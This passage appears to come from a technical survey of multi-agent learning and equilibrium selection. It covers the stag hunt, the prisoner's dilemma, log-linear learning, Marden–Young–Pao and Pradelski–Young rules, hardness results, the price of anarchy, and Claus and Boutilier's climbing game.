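The long-run behaviour of this rule has a simple formula in potential games, in which a single function φ records every agent's gain from changing alone. In the stag hunt, a hunter who moves from hare to stag while the partner hunts stag gains 4 − 3 = 1. A hunter who moves from stag to hare while the partner hunts hare gains 2 − 0 = 2. Setting φ to 0 when the hunters choose differently gives

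φ(Stag, Stag) = 1 and φ(Hare, Hare) = 2.

These are the same numbers as in the altered game above, where both hunters receive the potential as their reward. *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2010) gives this potential for every two-agent coordination game of this kind, along with the long-run share of time at each joint action a, which is proportional to exp(φ(a) / noise). The formula holds because, at these shares, the agents move from any joint action to a neighbouring one as often as they move back.

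At a noise level of 0.1 the weights are e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for stag, e²⁰, or about 485 million, for hare, and 1 for each mismatched pair. So the hunters spend more than 99.99% of their time at hare. Garrido-Merchán calculated the shares at three noise levels for a stag hunt with slightly different rewards but the same gains from switching:

| Noise | Both hunt stag | Both hunt hare | They differ |
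|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.9% | 42.7% | 31.4% |
| 0.5 | 11.5% | 85.3% | 3.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 99.995% | almost 0% |

Reducing the noise makes each hunter's choices more accurate but lowers the pair's average welfare. With the rewards used here, average welfare falls from about 4.7 at a noise level of 2 to almost exactly 4 at a noise level of 0.1, compared with 8 at the stag equilibrium.

More data would not help either, because at the hare equilibrium the learners' estimates of what each action yields are already correct. With a partner who hunts hare, hunting hare yields 2 and hunting stag yields 0. The gradient learners above had perfect information and still ended at hare. Longer training brings the noisy learners closer to their long-run shares, which favour hare, so a pair that starts at stag becomes more likely to leave it.

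The same formula covers any number of agents. In every potential game, log-linear learning with vanishing noise concentrates on the joint actions with the highest potential. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on this result to select equilibria in reinforcement learning. If all agents receive the same reward, that reward is the potential, so the learning rule selects the best outcome. In other potential games it can select a worse one, as it does here.

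### Time between switches

The long-run behavior can take many steps to appear. When both hunters are hunting stag and the noise level is 0.1, the one revising picks hare with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Half the time, the same hunter revises next and goes back to stag. The other half, the partner revises first and switches to hare too. On average, the pair therefore leaves the stag equilibrium after about 44,000 steps and, by the same reasoning, the hare equilibrium after about 970 million.

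Halving the noise to 0.05 makes the stag equilibrium last about 970 million steps too, so a training run of a few million steps that starts there would almost certainly end there, even though stag's share under the long-run formula is only about two in a billion. When noise is low and runs are short, the starting point predicts the final equilibrium better than the formula does.

Auletta and colleagues proved that in these coordination games the mixing time, the time the process needs to get close to its long-run shares from any start, grows exponentially as the noise falls. It can also grow exponentially with the number of agents. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2011) describes how, before the process mixes, the agents stay near one pattern of behaviour for so long that it looks permanent, then jump to another. *Convergence to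 Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) concludes that the long-run shares are good predictions only if the mixing time is short.

Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that the wait need not grow with the population if agents interact only with their neighbours. On a ring where each agent hunts with the two beside it, two adjacent hare hunters are enough for hare hunting to spread. The next agent along has one neighbour of each kind, so hunting hare earns it 2.5 on average, while hunting stag earns it 2. It switches to hare, which puts the agent after it in the same position, and that agent switches too.

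### Which mistakes agents make

All of these results depend on how agents make mistakes. In log-linear learning, mistakes that reduce an agent's payoff more are rarer. A hunter loses 1 by leaving stag and 2 by leaving hare, so the pair leaves stag much more often.

Many reinforcement learning agents explore differently, by choosing a random action with a fixed probability, however much reward this loses. Suppose two hunters revise one at a time and, apart from these random choices, always reply to the partner's last action. A single mistake then moves them from stag to hare half the time, and from hare to stag just as often, so they spend equal time at both equilibria. Fixed-rate mistakes favour hare only if switching equilibria takes more than one mistake, as in the large population or when agents reply to a sample of ten rounds.

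James Bergin and Barton Lipman made the general objection in 1996. They proved that if the probability of a mistake may depend on the current situation, a suitable choice of probabilities can make any strict equilibrium the stable one. Suppose members of the population of 100 make mistakes with probability ε when hare is the best reply, but only ε³ when stag is. The 34 mistakes that lead away from stag now have a probability of order ε¹⁰², smaller than the ε⁶⁷ for the 67 mistakes that lead back, so stag is stochastically stable. This is plausible, since people might well take more care when they have more to lose.

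Replies to Bergin and Lipman's theorem argue for particular assumptions about how agents make mistakes. Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull showed in 2002 that if agents can reduce their mistakes through effort, they try hardest to avoid the ones that would lose them the most payoff, and two-action coordination games again settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium. Blume showed in 2003 that a population also settles on it if the probability of a mistake depends only on the payoff lost, in the same way for both actions. These results cover a plausible family of rules but don't refute the theorem, so predicting that agents will choose hare still requires an assumption about how they make mistakes.

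These theorems also need an assumption about how agents choose when they do not err. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo studied agents that copy whichever action earned more on average in the last round. If two members of a hare-hunting population of 100 try the stag by mistake and happen to meet, they earn 4 each while everyone else earns 2, and the whole population copies them. Undoing this takes at least 21 mistakes, so the payoff-dominant equilibrium is stable. In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, the agents choose by a noisy rule that also reflects their attitude to risk. When the payoff-dominant equilibrium differs from the one that protects best against the worst case, agents whose appetite for risk is above a single threshold settle at the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and more cautious agents settle at the other.

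*Stochastic stability in spatial games* explains that, with three or more actions, an action that risk-dominates each of the others in pairwise comparison need not be stochastically stable, even under standard noise. In some models where agents play against their neighbours, an action is stochastically stable if it meets a stricter condition, which is that it is the best reply whenever the partner plays it with probability one half, whatever the partner does the rest of the time.

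Garrido-Merchán concludes from the log-linear calculation that independent learners with persistent exploration select the equilibrium that is most robust to the partner's mistakes, and that more samples, a larger network or a better learning rate would not change this. The point about samples is right, but the rest goes beyond what the theorem proves. Unlike an independent learner, a log-linear learner knows what each action would earn against its partner's current action and never revises at the same time as its partner. The theorem also has no learning rate, which can matter in repeated games.

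### How repetition multiplies equilibria

When the same agents meet again and again, and their policies can depend on earlier rounds, the number of equilibria grows enormously. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation, because a defector gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round. With discount factor γ, defecting brings no net gain if

2 ≤ 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2γ / (1 − γ), which means γ ≥ 1/2.

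The threat is credible because permanent mutual defection is itself an equilibrium, so neither agent gains by abandoning the punishment alone.

The folk theorem generalises this argument. If the agents are patient enough, every feasible set of average rewards that gives each agent more than its security level is the outcome of some equilibrium of the repeated game. A set of average rewards is feasible if the agents can produce it by mixing joint actions over time. An agent's security level is the lowest reward the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because an agent can always defect.

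Many of these equilibria are unattractive. For example, one agent can cooperate in every round while the other defects in every other round, with permanent defection as the punishment for any departure. Over time the first agent averages 1.5 per round and the second 4. The first agent accepts this because punishment would leave it with 1, and the arrangement is an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least about 0.84. It is even Pareto-efficient.

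In the stag hunt the security level is 2. Repetition adds equilibria in which each hunter averages anything between 2 and 4, but none improves on hunting the stag together, which is already an equilibrium of a single round. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* points to this as the difference between the two games, since memory creates better equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the stag hunt.

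Learners can settle at many of these outcomes. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, proved a folk theorem for independent Q-learning and a family of gradient-type rules. Their agents see all past actions but remember only a fixed number of rounds. The theorem covers any feasible rewards above the security levels, calculated for punishments without randomising. If the agents are patient enough, remember enough rounds and take small enough steps, there is a strict equilibrium with approximately those rewards, and learners that start close enough to it stay there with high probability.

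The theorem is local, and Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave open how large the basins are. They call collusion between pricing algorithms an inherent feature of multi-agent reinforcement learning, which is more than they prove, because the basins could be so small that learners almost never start inside one. Finding out whether pricing algorithms do learn to punish price cuts requires experiments and market data.

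In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) calculated bounds on the basins in a small repeated game, the prisoner's dilemma. If agents remember only the last round, each has 16 deterministic policies, and three of the 256 joint policies are equilibria. To make the calculation manageable, they let agents condition their actions only on whether both cooperated in the last round. This leaves two equilibria for a range of discount factors and exploration rates. In one, both agents always defect. In the other, both play a forgiving version of permanent punishment, cooperating if both cooperated in the last round and defecting otherwise.

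Their agents hold their policies fixed for a batch of rounds, estimate what each action is worth against the other agent's current policy, and then move their stored values a fraction of the way towards the new estimates. This fraction, the learning rate, affects how often agents reach each equilibrium, but not which joint policies are equilibria. When the learning rate is very small and the estimates are exact, agents reach the cooperative equilibrium from between 1/16 and 3/4 of random starts, depending on the rewards, the discount factor and the exploration rate. Slower learning makes agents more likely to reach whichever equilibrium has the larger gaps in value between the competing actions, which is sometimes cooperation and sometimes defection.

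Noisy learners tend to choose the safe equilibrium in the stag hunt, but this tendency doesn't generally carry over to repeated games. Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn found in 2023 that the random errors in estimates from small batches roughly doubled the frequency of cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory.

### What reasonable players should choose

In 1988, Harsanyi and Selten asked instead what fully rational players ought to do. They argued for hunting the stag because each player can see that hunting it together is best for both, and knows that the other can see this too. Risk dominance matters to a player who doubts what the other will do. They thought rational players in this position had no grounds for doubt, so their theory applied payoff dominance first and used risk dominance only where payoff dominance did not select an equilibrium.

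A hunter should go for the stag if the other is likely enough to do so, but the other faces the same problem. Reasoning about best replies alone therefore can't give either hunter the confidence to go for the stag. Some economists and philosophers, including Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach, have responded that people can reason as a team. They ask "what should we do?" and then each does their part, which leads them to hunt the stag. But this is a different account of rationality, in which the group makes the choice.

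Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that if the hunters promise each other beforehand to go for the stag, their promises are no evidence of what they will do. A hunter who plans to catch a hare earns 3 if the other goes for the stag and 2 if the other also hunts hare. He therefore wants the other to go for the stag whatever he intends to do himself, and would make the promise either way. Anyone who doubted him before the promise should doubt him just as much afterwards.

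This argument depends on the value of a hare varying with what the other hunter does. If a hare were always worth 2, someone planning to catch one would gain nothing from lying, and the promise could count as evidence. In the 1980s, Joseph Farrell had defended a weaker test, under which a promise deserves belief if the speaker would want to keep it once the other believed it. The promise to hunt stag passes, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best by hunting stag too. Aumann argues that passing this test doesn't give the listener a reason to believe the promise in the first place. Whether people believe such promises anyway is an empirical question.

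In his 1995 theory, Harsanyi gave up payoff dominance and relied on risk dominance, because he had come to see payoff dominance as a principle of collective rationality and wanted a theory based only on individual rationality. A 1993 theorem by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme supports this choice. Suppose each hunter sees the value of a stag with a tiny private error, and stags are sometimes worth so little that the hare is better whatever the other hunter does. A hunter who sees a value just above that level knows the other may have seen one just below it, and so chooses the hare as well. The same reasoning applies to the next value up, and stops only where the stag becomes risk-dominant. Even perfectly rational hunters with almost perfect information therefore choose the hare in the game above.

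## Theorems on learning efficient outcomes

Most learning rules cannot aim at efficient outcomes, because each agent responds only to what it gains by changing its own action. That is why gradient learners behaved the same in the altered stag hunt, where the hare equilibrium is the better one. A similar change to the prisoner's dilemma makes its inefficient equilibrium efficient. Add 4 to each agent's reward whenever the other agent defects:

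| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 4, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 4 | 5, 5 |

The extra 4 does not depend on an agent's own action, so exact gradient learners follow the same path in both games and end at mutual defection. In the original game, mutual defection gives each agent 1, when both could have had 3. In the new game, it gives each agent 5, the largest reward in the table, and mutual cooperation is the worst outcome for both.

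Two games are strategically equivalent if, for every agent, the difference between its rewards in the two games does not depend on its own action. Any pure equilibrium becomes efficient in some equivalent game: pay each agent a large enough bonus whenever all the others play their part in that equilibrium. A large enough fine in place of the bonus makes the same equilibrium inefficient. Gradient learners, best-reply learners and log-linear learners behave identically in all these games, so no theorem can show that they reach efficient outcomes in general. (Q-learners store estimates of the reward itself, so the equivalence is not exact for them, but they too choose by comparing their own actions.)

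A positive theorem therefore requires either a weaker standard that does not depend on such bonuses or a learning rule that responds to the size of the reward.

### What stable mixed equilibria guarantee

So and Ma weaken the standard. Given an equilibrium π*, they compare an agent's reward with what it would have earned by keeping to its equilibrium policy while the others did whatever they did:

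ũᵢ(π) = uᵢ(π) − uᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ).

Bonuses that depend only on the other agents cancel out of this difference. An equilibrium is strategically Pareto optimal if no joint policy makes ũ positive for every agent at once. This is a form of weak Pareto optimality because it rules out only changes that benefit every agent.

Games with two agents and two actions show the connection to learning. Let x and y be the distances of the two agents' probabilities from a mixed equilibrium. In the stag hunt, both values of ũ equal 3xy. If both agents shift towards the stag, both values are positive, so the mixed equilibrium fails the test. In matching pennies, the values are 4xy and −4xy, so any change that helps one agent hurts the other, and the mixed equilibrium passes.

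The same coefficients determine stability. If the two values are axy and bxy, the eigenvalues of the learners' motion are √(ab) and −√(ab). When a and b have the same sign, one eigenvalue is positive and the learners drift away. When the signs differ, both are imaginary and the learners circle. So learners can stay near a mixed equilibrium of this kind only if their interests conflict there.

So and Ma extend this to any number of agents and actions. They call an equilibrium uniformly stable if the eigenvalues stay purely imaginary however each agent adjusts the size and direction of its steps, as long as each step still raises that agent's reward. The definition covers all such adjustments because uncoupled agents don't know how the others learn. If the condition holds throughout a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, the equilibrium is strategically Pareto optimal, at least compared with nearby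 joint policies.

The proof uses the fact that imaginary eigenvalues come in pairs, iλ and −iλ, whose product λ² cannot be negative. Slowing some agents' learning almost to a standstill shows that this also holds for the matrix of any smaller group, so all the corresponding determinants are zero or positive. A 1973 result by Jorge Moré and Werner Rheinboldt then implies that at every nearby joint policy, at least one agent does not gain.

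Strict equilibria have no such guarantee. Measured from the hare equilibrium, ũ at (Stag, Stag) is 4 − 3 = 1 for both hunters, yet learners that start near the hare equilibrium stay there. So and Ma also describe a game with three actions each in which a strict equilibrium gives both agents 2 and another outcome gives both 4. Each agent's rewards in this game sum to zero against every action of the other, so bonuses do not cause the gap.

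The result for mixed equilibria does not rule out outcomes that leave every agent worse off than it could be. Suppose each agent in matching pennies also receives 10 whenever the other shows heads. The learners keep circling the same equilibrium, where they average 5 each, although they would earn 11 and 9 if both always showed heads. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma also passes So and Ma's test. When both agents cooperate, each earns 2 less than it would by defecting against a cooperator, so ũ is negative. So and Ma's result covers only the part of the reward that an agent can influence itself, although they liken it to the invisible hand of classical economics.

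So and Ma leave open whether some uncoupled rule always moves away from an inefficient mixed equilibrium in a direction that benefits everyone. Ordinary gradient learners do not always do so. In a stag hunt, for example, they can move from the mixed equilibrium to both hunting hare, which lowers each player's payoff from about 2.67 to 2.

### A rule that responds to the size of the reward

In a wind farm, each turbine slows the wind for those behind it, so turbines that each maximise their own power can reduce the total. If engineers could calculate how much each turbine adds to total power, they could use that figure as its reward. Total power would then be the potential of the game, and log-linear learning would find its maximum. But engineers don't understand the airflow between turbines well enough to calculate each turbine's contribution.

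Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, devised a rule that needs only each agent's own actions and rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each agent stores a benchmark action, a benchmark reward and a "mood", a variable with the two values content and discontent. A small number ε controls the noise, and c is a constant larger than the number of agents, n. In every round:

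1. A content agent repeats its benchmark action, except that with probability εᶜ it experiments with a different one.
2. A discontent agent picks an action uniformly at random.
3. If a content agent's action and reward both match its benchmarks, nothing changes.
4. Otherwise the agent adopts its latest action and reward u as its benchmarks. It becomes content with probability ε^(1 − u), and discontent if not.

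If ε is 0.01, an agent that has just received 0.9 becomes content with probability 63%, and one that has received 0.1 with probability 1.6%.

No agent knows the welfare of any outcome, but the probabilities multiply in a way that brings it in. When all agents are discontent and happen to play the joint action a, they all become content at once with probability

ε^(1 − u₁) × ε^(1 − u₂) × … × ε^(1 − uₙ) = ε^(n − W(a)),

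which is largest where welfare W(a) is highest. Leaving a settled outcome takes one experiment, whatever its welfare. The experiment changes somebody's reward, that agent becomes discontent and starts acting at random, and the disturbance spreads until everyone is discontent. All settled outcomes therefore last about equally long, but the agents enter the best one most easily. Marden and colleagues proved that, as ε goes to zero, only outcomes with the highest possible welfare are stochastically stable, meaning that they keep a positive share of the time in the long run.

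This is more than Pareto efficiency, despite the title, and more than ordinary learners could achieve. The rule settles on mutual cooperation in the original prisoner's dilemma but on mutual defection in the version at the start of this section, because it responds to the rewards themselves, which differ between the two games.

Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of a single round. An agent that experiments with defection receives more, but its partner's reward drops to zero. The partner then almost certainly becomes discontent and begins to act at random, so the gain rarely lasts. This resembles the punishments in the folk theorem, except that the agents neither observe each other's actions nor intend to punish anyone.

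The guarantee requires the game to be interdependent, which means that at any joint action, every group that leaves out at least one agent must be able to change the reward of someone outside it. Marden and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without this condition, using a game in which the row agent earns 1/2 from A and 1/4 from B, whatever the column agent does. The column agent earns 1/4 if both play A, 3/4 if both play B, and nothing if their actions differ. The best outcome is (B, B), with a welfare of 1. But a discontent column agent cannot change the row agent's reward, and the row agent earns more by playing A, so (A, A) is stochastically stable, with a welfare of only 3/4.

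The more serious drawback is how long learning takes. In Marden and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 1/2 each, mutual defection pays 1/3 each, and a lone defector gets 2/3 while its partner gets nothing. Cooperation has a welfare of 1 and every other outcome 2/3, so the agents spend roughly ε^(−1/3) times as long at cooperation as at any other outcome. A ratio of 10 requires ε to be 0.001, and even with c as low as 2, each agent then experiments about once in a million rounds. With the same c, a ratio of 100 requires ε to be one in a million, and each agent experiments about once in a trillion rounds. Since c has to grow with the number of agents, ten agents with ε at 0.001 would each experiment about once in 10³⁰ rounds.

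### Restricting the choice to equilibria

A designer may prefer an outcome in which no agent can gain by changing only its own action. Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, changed how content agents respond to changes in reward. A content agent that experiments now keeps the new action only if its reward rises, and a larger gain makes it more likely to do so. If its reward changes when it has not experimented, it waits another round before reacting. It becomes discontent if its reward is lower for two rounds, but if its reward is higher for two rounds, it stays content and raises its benchmark. Discontent agents still act at random and are more likely to settle when their reward is higher.

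At a pure equilibrium, no agent can raise its reward by experimenting alone, so it takes at least two experiments to make the agents leave. At other outcomes, one successful experiment can be enough. Equilibria therefore last much longer than other outcomes, and among equilibria, discontent agents most easily enter the one with the highest welfare. In an interdependent game with at least one pure equilibrium, this rule selects the pure equilibrium with the highest welfare. It selects mutual stag hunting in the stag hunt, but mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, where that is the only equilibrium.

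If there is no pure equilibrium, the rule selects the outcome that maximizes a weighted difference between welfare and the largest gain any agent could make by switching alone. Pradelski and Young illustrate this with a game whose best outcome gives each agent 30, though one of them could gain 10 by switching. With equal weights, this outcome scores 60 − 10 = 50, while another outcome, with a welfare of 47 and a largest gain of 6, scores 41. The second outcome is selected only if the weight on the largest gain is more than 3.25 times the weight on welfare.

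This rule can be even slower. In one of Pradelski and Young's examples, two agents earn 50 each at the payoff-dominant equilibrium and 40 each at the risk-dominant one. Discontent agents settle on the better equilibrium with a probability of order ε^0.10 and on the worse one with a probability of order ε^0.12. For the better one to be ten times as common, ε, which is also the probability of an experiment, would have to be around 10⁻⁵⁰. Making the agents more sensitive to differences in reward helps, but within the theorem's limits ε would still have to be about 10⁻⁸.

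Pradelski and Young acknowledge that their rule compares one agent's rewards with another's. Multiplying an agent's rewards by a constant gives that agent more influence over which outcome the group settles on. An agent that can choose how it responds to its own rewards can exploit this.

### One agent that does not follow the rule

Both guarantees assume that every agent runs the same algorithm. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, asked what happens to Marden, Young and Pao's rule when one agent doesn't follow it. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 0.5, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 0.8 while its partner gets 0.

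Suppose one agent is faulty and always cooperates, which is its part in the best outcome. The other agent's reward then depends only on its own action, so it learns to defect for 0.8 rather than cooperate for 0.5, and welfare falls from 1 to 0.8. If the faulty agent acts at random instead, the other's reward keeps changing, so it almost never stays content and ends up acting at random too. Average welfare is then 0.75. A single random agent also keeps all the others discontent in larger interdependent games.

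A self-interested agent can do better by being harder to satisfy. Shah and Marden let an agent become content with probability ε^(b(1 − u)), where a larger b makes it less willing to settle for a low reward. If the others all use the same b and one agent doubles its own, the group maximises a sum in which that agent's reward counts twice. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation then scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, while the outcome in which only the agent with the larger b defects scores 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the group settles on the second. Shah and Marden also constructed a rule that a deviating agent can use to always bring the group to that agent's favourite outcome. An agent using this rule never experiments while content, but quickly abandons any outcome that gives it less than its maximum reward. To set up the rule, the agent must know its highest possible reward and the smallest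 difference between its rewards.

Shah and Marden proved that for every completely uncoupled algorithm that maximises welfare in all interdependent games, there is a game in which some agent gains by deviating. That agent runs the prescribed algorithm but feeds it false rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could replace 0.8 with 0.9, 0.5 with 0.02 and 0.2 with 0.01. The other agent sees exactly what it would see if these rewards were real, so the algorithm maximises the false total, which is 0.52 when both agents cooperate and 0.9 when the deviating agent defects alone.

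Faulty agents lead to a similar impossibility. In one of Shah and Marden's three-agent games, the third agent is stuck on one action, and the first then receives 0 for playing A and 0.1 for playing B, whatever the second does. A is best for the group because it allows the second agent to earn 0.9. In another game, the first agent's rewards are the same, but the second agent cannot earn 0.9, and B is best for the group. The first agent cannot tell which game it is in, so any completely uncoupled rule must fail in at least one of them.

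These theorems prove only that some games are bad cases. If all agents receive the same reward, for instance, none can gain by steering the group away from the best outcome. Deviation for private gain is also of little concern when one owner controls all the agents, as in a wind farm, though a turbine could realistically jam. When agents belong to different owners, such as rival firms, the incentive to deviate directly threatens the guarantee.

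### Several states, and messages between agents

The theorems so far concern one-step games played repeatedly. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* extends them to stochastic games with a fixed number of stages. For each state and stage, the agents estimate the return from each joint action, including later rewards. They treat these estimates as the reward table of a one-step game and apply a known rule to it. In the last stage, the table contains only immediate rewards, so the one-step theorem applies directly. Once behaviour there has settled, the estimates for the previous stage settle too, and the same argument applies to each earlier stage in turn.

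Marden, Young and Pao's rule still leads to the policy with the highest welfare, and Pradelski and Young's still leads to the best equilibrium if a suitable one exists. The experiment in the same work used a two-stage stag hunt, in which hunters received 3.75 each if both chose the stag twice and 1 each if both chose the hare. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates, play concentrated on the hare under log-linear learning and on the stag under Marden, Young and Pao's rule. The learning time can therefore be tolerable in a small game where the better outcome is much better.

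The extension also requires agents to observe one another's actions, so they are no longer completely uncoupled, and to estimate a value for every joint action. With ten agents and five actions each, that is nearly 10 million estimates per state. Interdependence must hold in every state and at every stage, and the theorem gives no bound on how long learning takes.

Agents can learn faster if they communicate. Kiremitci and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks*, see the slowness of the earlier rules as an obstacle to using them, and let agents send one another single bits. At the start of each learning phase, every agent picks a random action and mostly sticks to it, occasionally trying others. At the end of the phase, it checks whether the action was close enough to a best reply. If so, it sends a 1 with a probability that rises with its reward,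 and otherwise it sends a 0. These probabilities multiply as they do in the content/discontent rule, so all agents send a 1 most often at the equilibrium with the highest welfare. After the last phase, each agent commits to the action it had chosen most often in phases where every agent sent a 1.

When links fail, agents pass on time-stamped tables of recent votes so that a missing vote can arrive later by another route. Kiremitci and Sayin proved that the total shortfall from the best equilibrium grows only logarithmically with time, apart from a loss proportional to the rate of trials within phases. That loss arises because the trials slightly alter the game the agents are learning. The proof assumes that this altered game has a unique best equilibrium and that phases are long enough to make estimation errors negligible.

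They tested the method on a random game with seven agents and three actions each. The game had three pure equilibria, none of which was the outcome with the highest welfare. With a tenth of the links failing at any time, the agents approached the welfare of the best equilibrium in a million phases of 250 rounds each. The game has 2,187 joint actions, so the agents tried each more than 400 times on average. Twenty agents with three actions each would have about 3.5 billion joint actions, and the number of phases used in the proof grows with the square of the number of joint actions.

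Communication can also replace interdependence. In 2013 Anup Menon and John Baras showed that if agents use binary messages to tell each other whether they are content or discontent, they need only be connected through some combination of messages and effects on one another's rewards. Shah and Marden suggest that communication might also provide robustness. Kiremitci and Sayin's theorem does not establish this, because it assumes that everyone votes as instructed. An agent that sent a 1 only at its own favourite equilibrium could bias the count, much as a deviant agent biases the outcome when there are no messages.

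### How hard it is to find the best equilibrium

Some of this slowness is unavoidable. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, for which researchers have found none despite decades of trying. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

*Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proves that it is NP-hard to tell whether a game has a Nash equilibrium with at least a given welfare. This holds for symmetric two-player games, even if the given welfare is the most that any outcome offers. It is also NP-hard to tell whether a Pareto-optimal equilibrium exists. The proof turns a logical formula into a game that always has a poor equilibrium, and has a good one only if the formula can be true. Finding the good equilibrium would therefore settle whether the formula can be true, a standard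 hard problem.

The difficulty in two-player games comes from mixed equilibria. Finding the best pure equilibrium, or the outcome with the highest welfare, only requires checking every cell of the reward table, which takes time roughly proportional to the table's size. With many agents, this search also becomes difficult because the table grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Accepting an approximate equilibrium makes the problem easier only if the approximation is loose enough. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent may still be able to gain up to 1/2 by changing alone, a simple algorithm finds the best such outcome, as Austrin (2011) showed in *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium*. Any stricter tolerance makes the problem as hard as finding a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network, for which nobody knows a fast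 method. *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2016) shows that the problem remains hard even if the welfare may fall slightly short of the best that approximate equilibria can offer.

No-regret learning targets only coarse correlated equilibria, which are much easier to find than Nash equilibria. With two players, linear programming can quickly find the one with the highest welfare. But *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015) concludes that in several kinds of game with many players, no fast algorithm can guarantee any worthwhile fraction of the highest welfare unless P = NP. These games have a short description, such as a road network, but their full reward tables would be too large to write down.

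Even two no-regret learners face a limit on how quickly they can reach good outcomes. After T rounds, their play forms an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium that weights T joint policies equally. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (2024) proves that if T is noticeably smaller than the number of actions, it is NP-hard to compute an equilibrium of this form whose welfare is within any fixed fraction of the best. The same holds for maximising the reward of the worse-off player.

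None of this contradicts Marden, Young and Pao's theorem, which guarantees the best outcome eventually but doesn't limit how long it takes. The hardness results are also about worst cases, and the games people build may well be easier.

### Bounding the loss instead

The price of anarchy compares the welfare of the worst equilibrium with the highest welfare possible. It shows how bad an equilibrium can be when agents cannot be sure of reaching the best outcome. The worst equilibrium achieves a third of the highest possible welfare in the prisoner's dilemma (2 out of 6) and half in the stag hunt (4 out of 8).

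Road traffic is the best-known application. Suppose drivers can choose between a road that always takes an hour and another that takes x hours when a fraction x of them use it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends an hour. The lowest possible average is 45 minutes, which they would reach if half of them took each road. Average travel time at equilibrium is therefore 4/3 of the minimum. In 2002 Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos published a proof that this is the worst possible ratio in any road network where travel times rise linearly with traffic.

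A bound on equilibria would be of little use to learners that never reach one, but in 2009 Roughgarden showed that many of these bounds also cover no-regret learning. Let a* be the outcome with the highest welfare. Suppose there are numbers λ and μ such that, for every joint action a,

Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) ≥ λW(a*) − μW(a).

The left-hand side adds up what each agent would earn by switching alone to its part in the best outcome. At an equilibrium no agent gains by such a switch, so W(a) is at least as large as the left-hand side. Rearranging gives

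W(a) ≥ λ / (1 + μ) × W(a*).

No-regret learners satisfy the same inequality on average, because none of them would have earned more by always playing the action aᵢ*. Their average welfare therefore meets the bound even if their policies never converge.

The stag hunt satisfies the condition with λ = 2 and μ = 4, which guarantees 2/5 of the highest welfare, or 3.2 out of 8. This bound is somewhat loose, since each hunter can secure a payoff of 2 by always hunting the hare, which makes the true minimum welfare for no-regret learners 4. Finding the best bound this method can give may be impractical in larger games. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) proves that calculating it is NP-hard in games with many players and a short description.

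A price-of-anarchy bound depends on the game's rewards, not just the learning rule. Gradient learners end with a third of the highest welfare in the original prisoner's dilemma and all of it in the strategically equivalent version. A designer who can change the agents' incentives therefore has another way to improve the outcome. In the two-road example, a toll that drivers value at half an hour of their time would make them split evenly, which minimises the average travel time. Pradelski and Young point out that such tolls require a central body to set them, which completely uncoupled rules were meant to avoid.

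## Experiments where the agents share a best outcome

When all agents receive the same reward, the goal is not in dispute, so an experimenter can count how often they reach the best joint policy. If the agents miss it, the cause is poor coordination, since they have no conflict of interest. This section also includes the stag hunt because both hunters prefer the same outcome, even though their rewards can differ.

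### The climbing and penalty games

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced two small games that researchers still use as tests. In both, two agents choose among three actions at the same time and receive the same number. This is the climbing game, with each action's average reward against a partner that picks at random:

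| | A | B | C | Row agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| **Column agent's average** | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

The best outcome is (A, A), with a payoff of 11. But averaged over the column agent's three actions, the row agent's payoff for A is (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33, the lowest of its three actions. For the column agent, A's average is only slightly higher than B's and far lower than C's. Early in training, each agent's partner acts almost at random, so independent learners receive roughly these average payoffs, and both start to favour C.

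Claus and Boutilier followed a pair of Q-learners whose exploration decreased over 2,500 rounds. The agents first settled on (C, C), which gives a reward of 5 and is not an equilibrium. While the column agent plays C, the row agent can get 6 by switching to B, and the column agent can then get 7 by switching to B too. The pair stayed at (B, B), an equilibrium, because the reward drops from 7 to −30 if only one agent tries A. To reach the reward of 11 at (A, A), both would have to switch at once.

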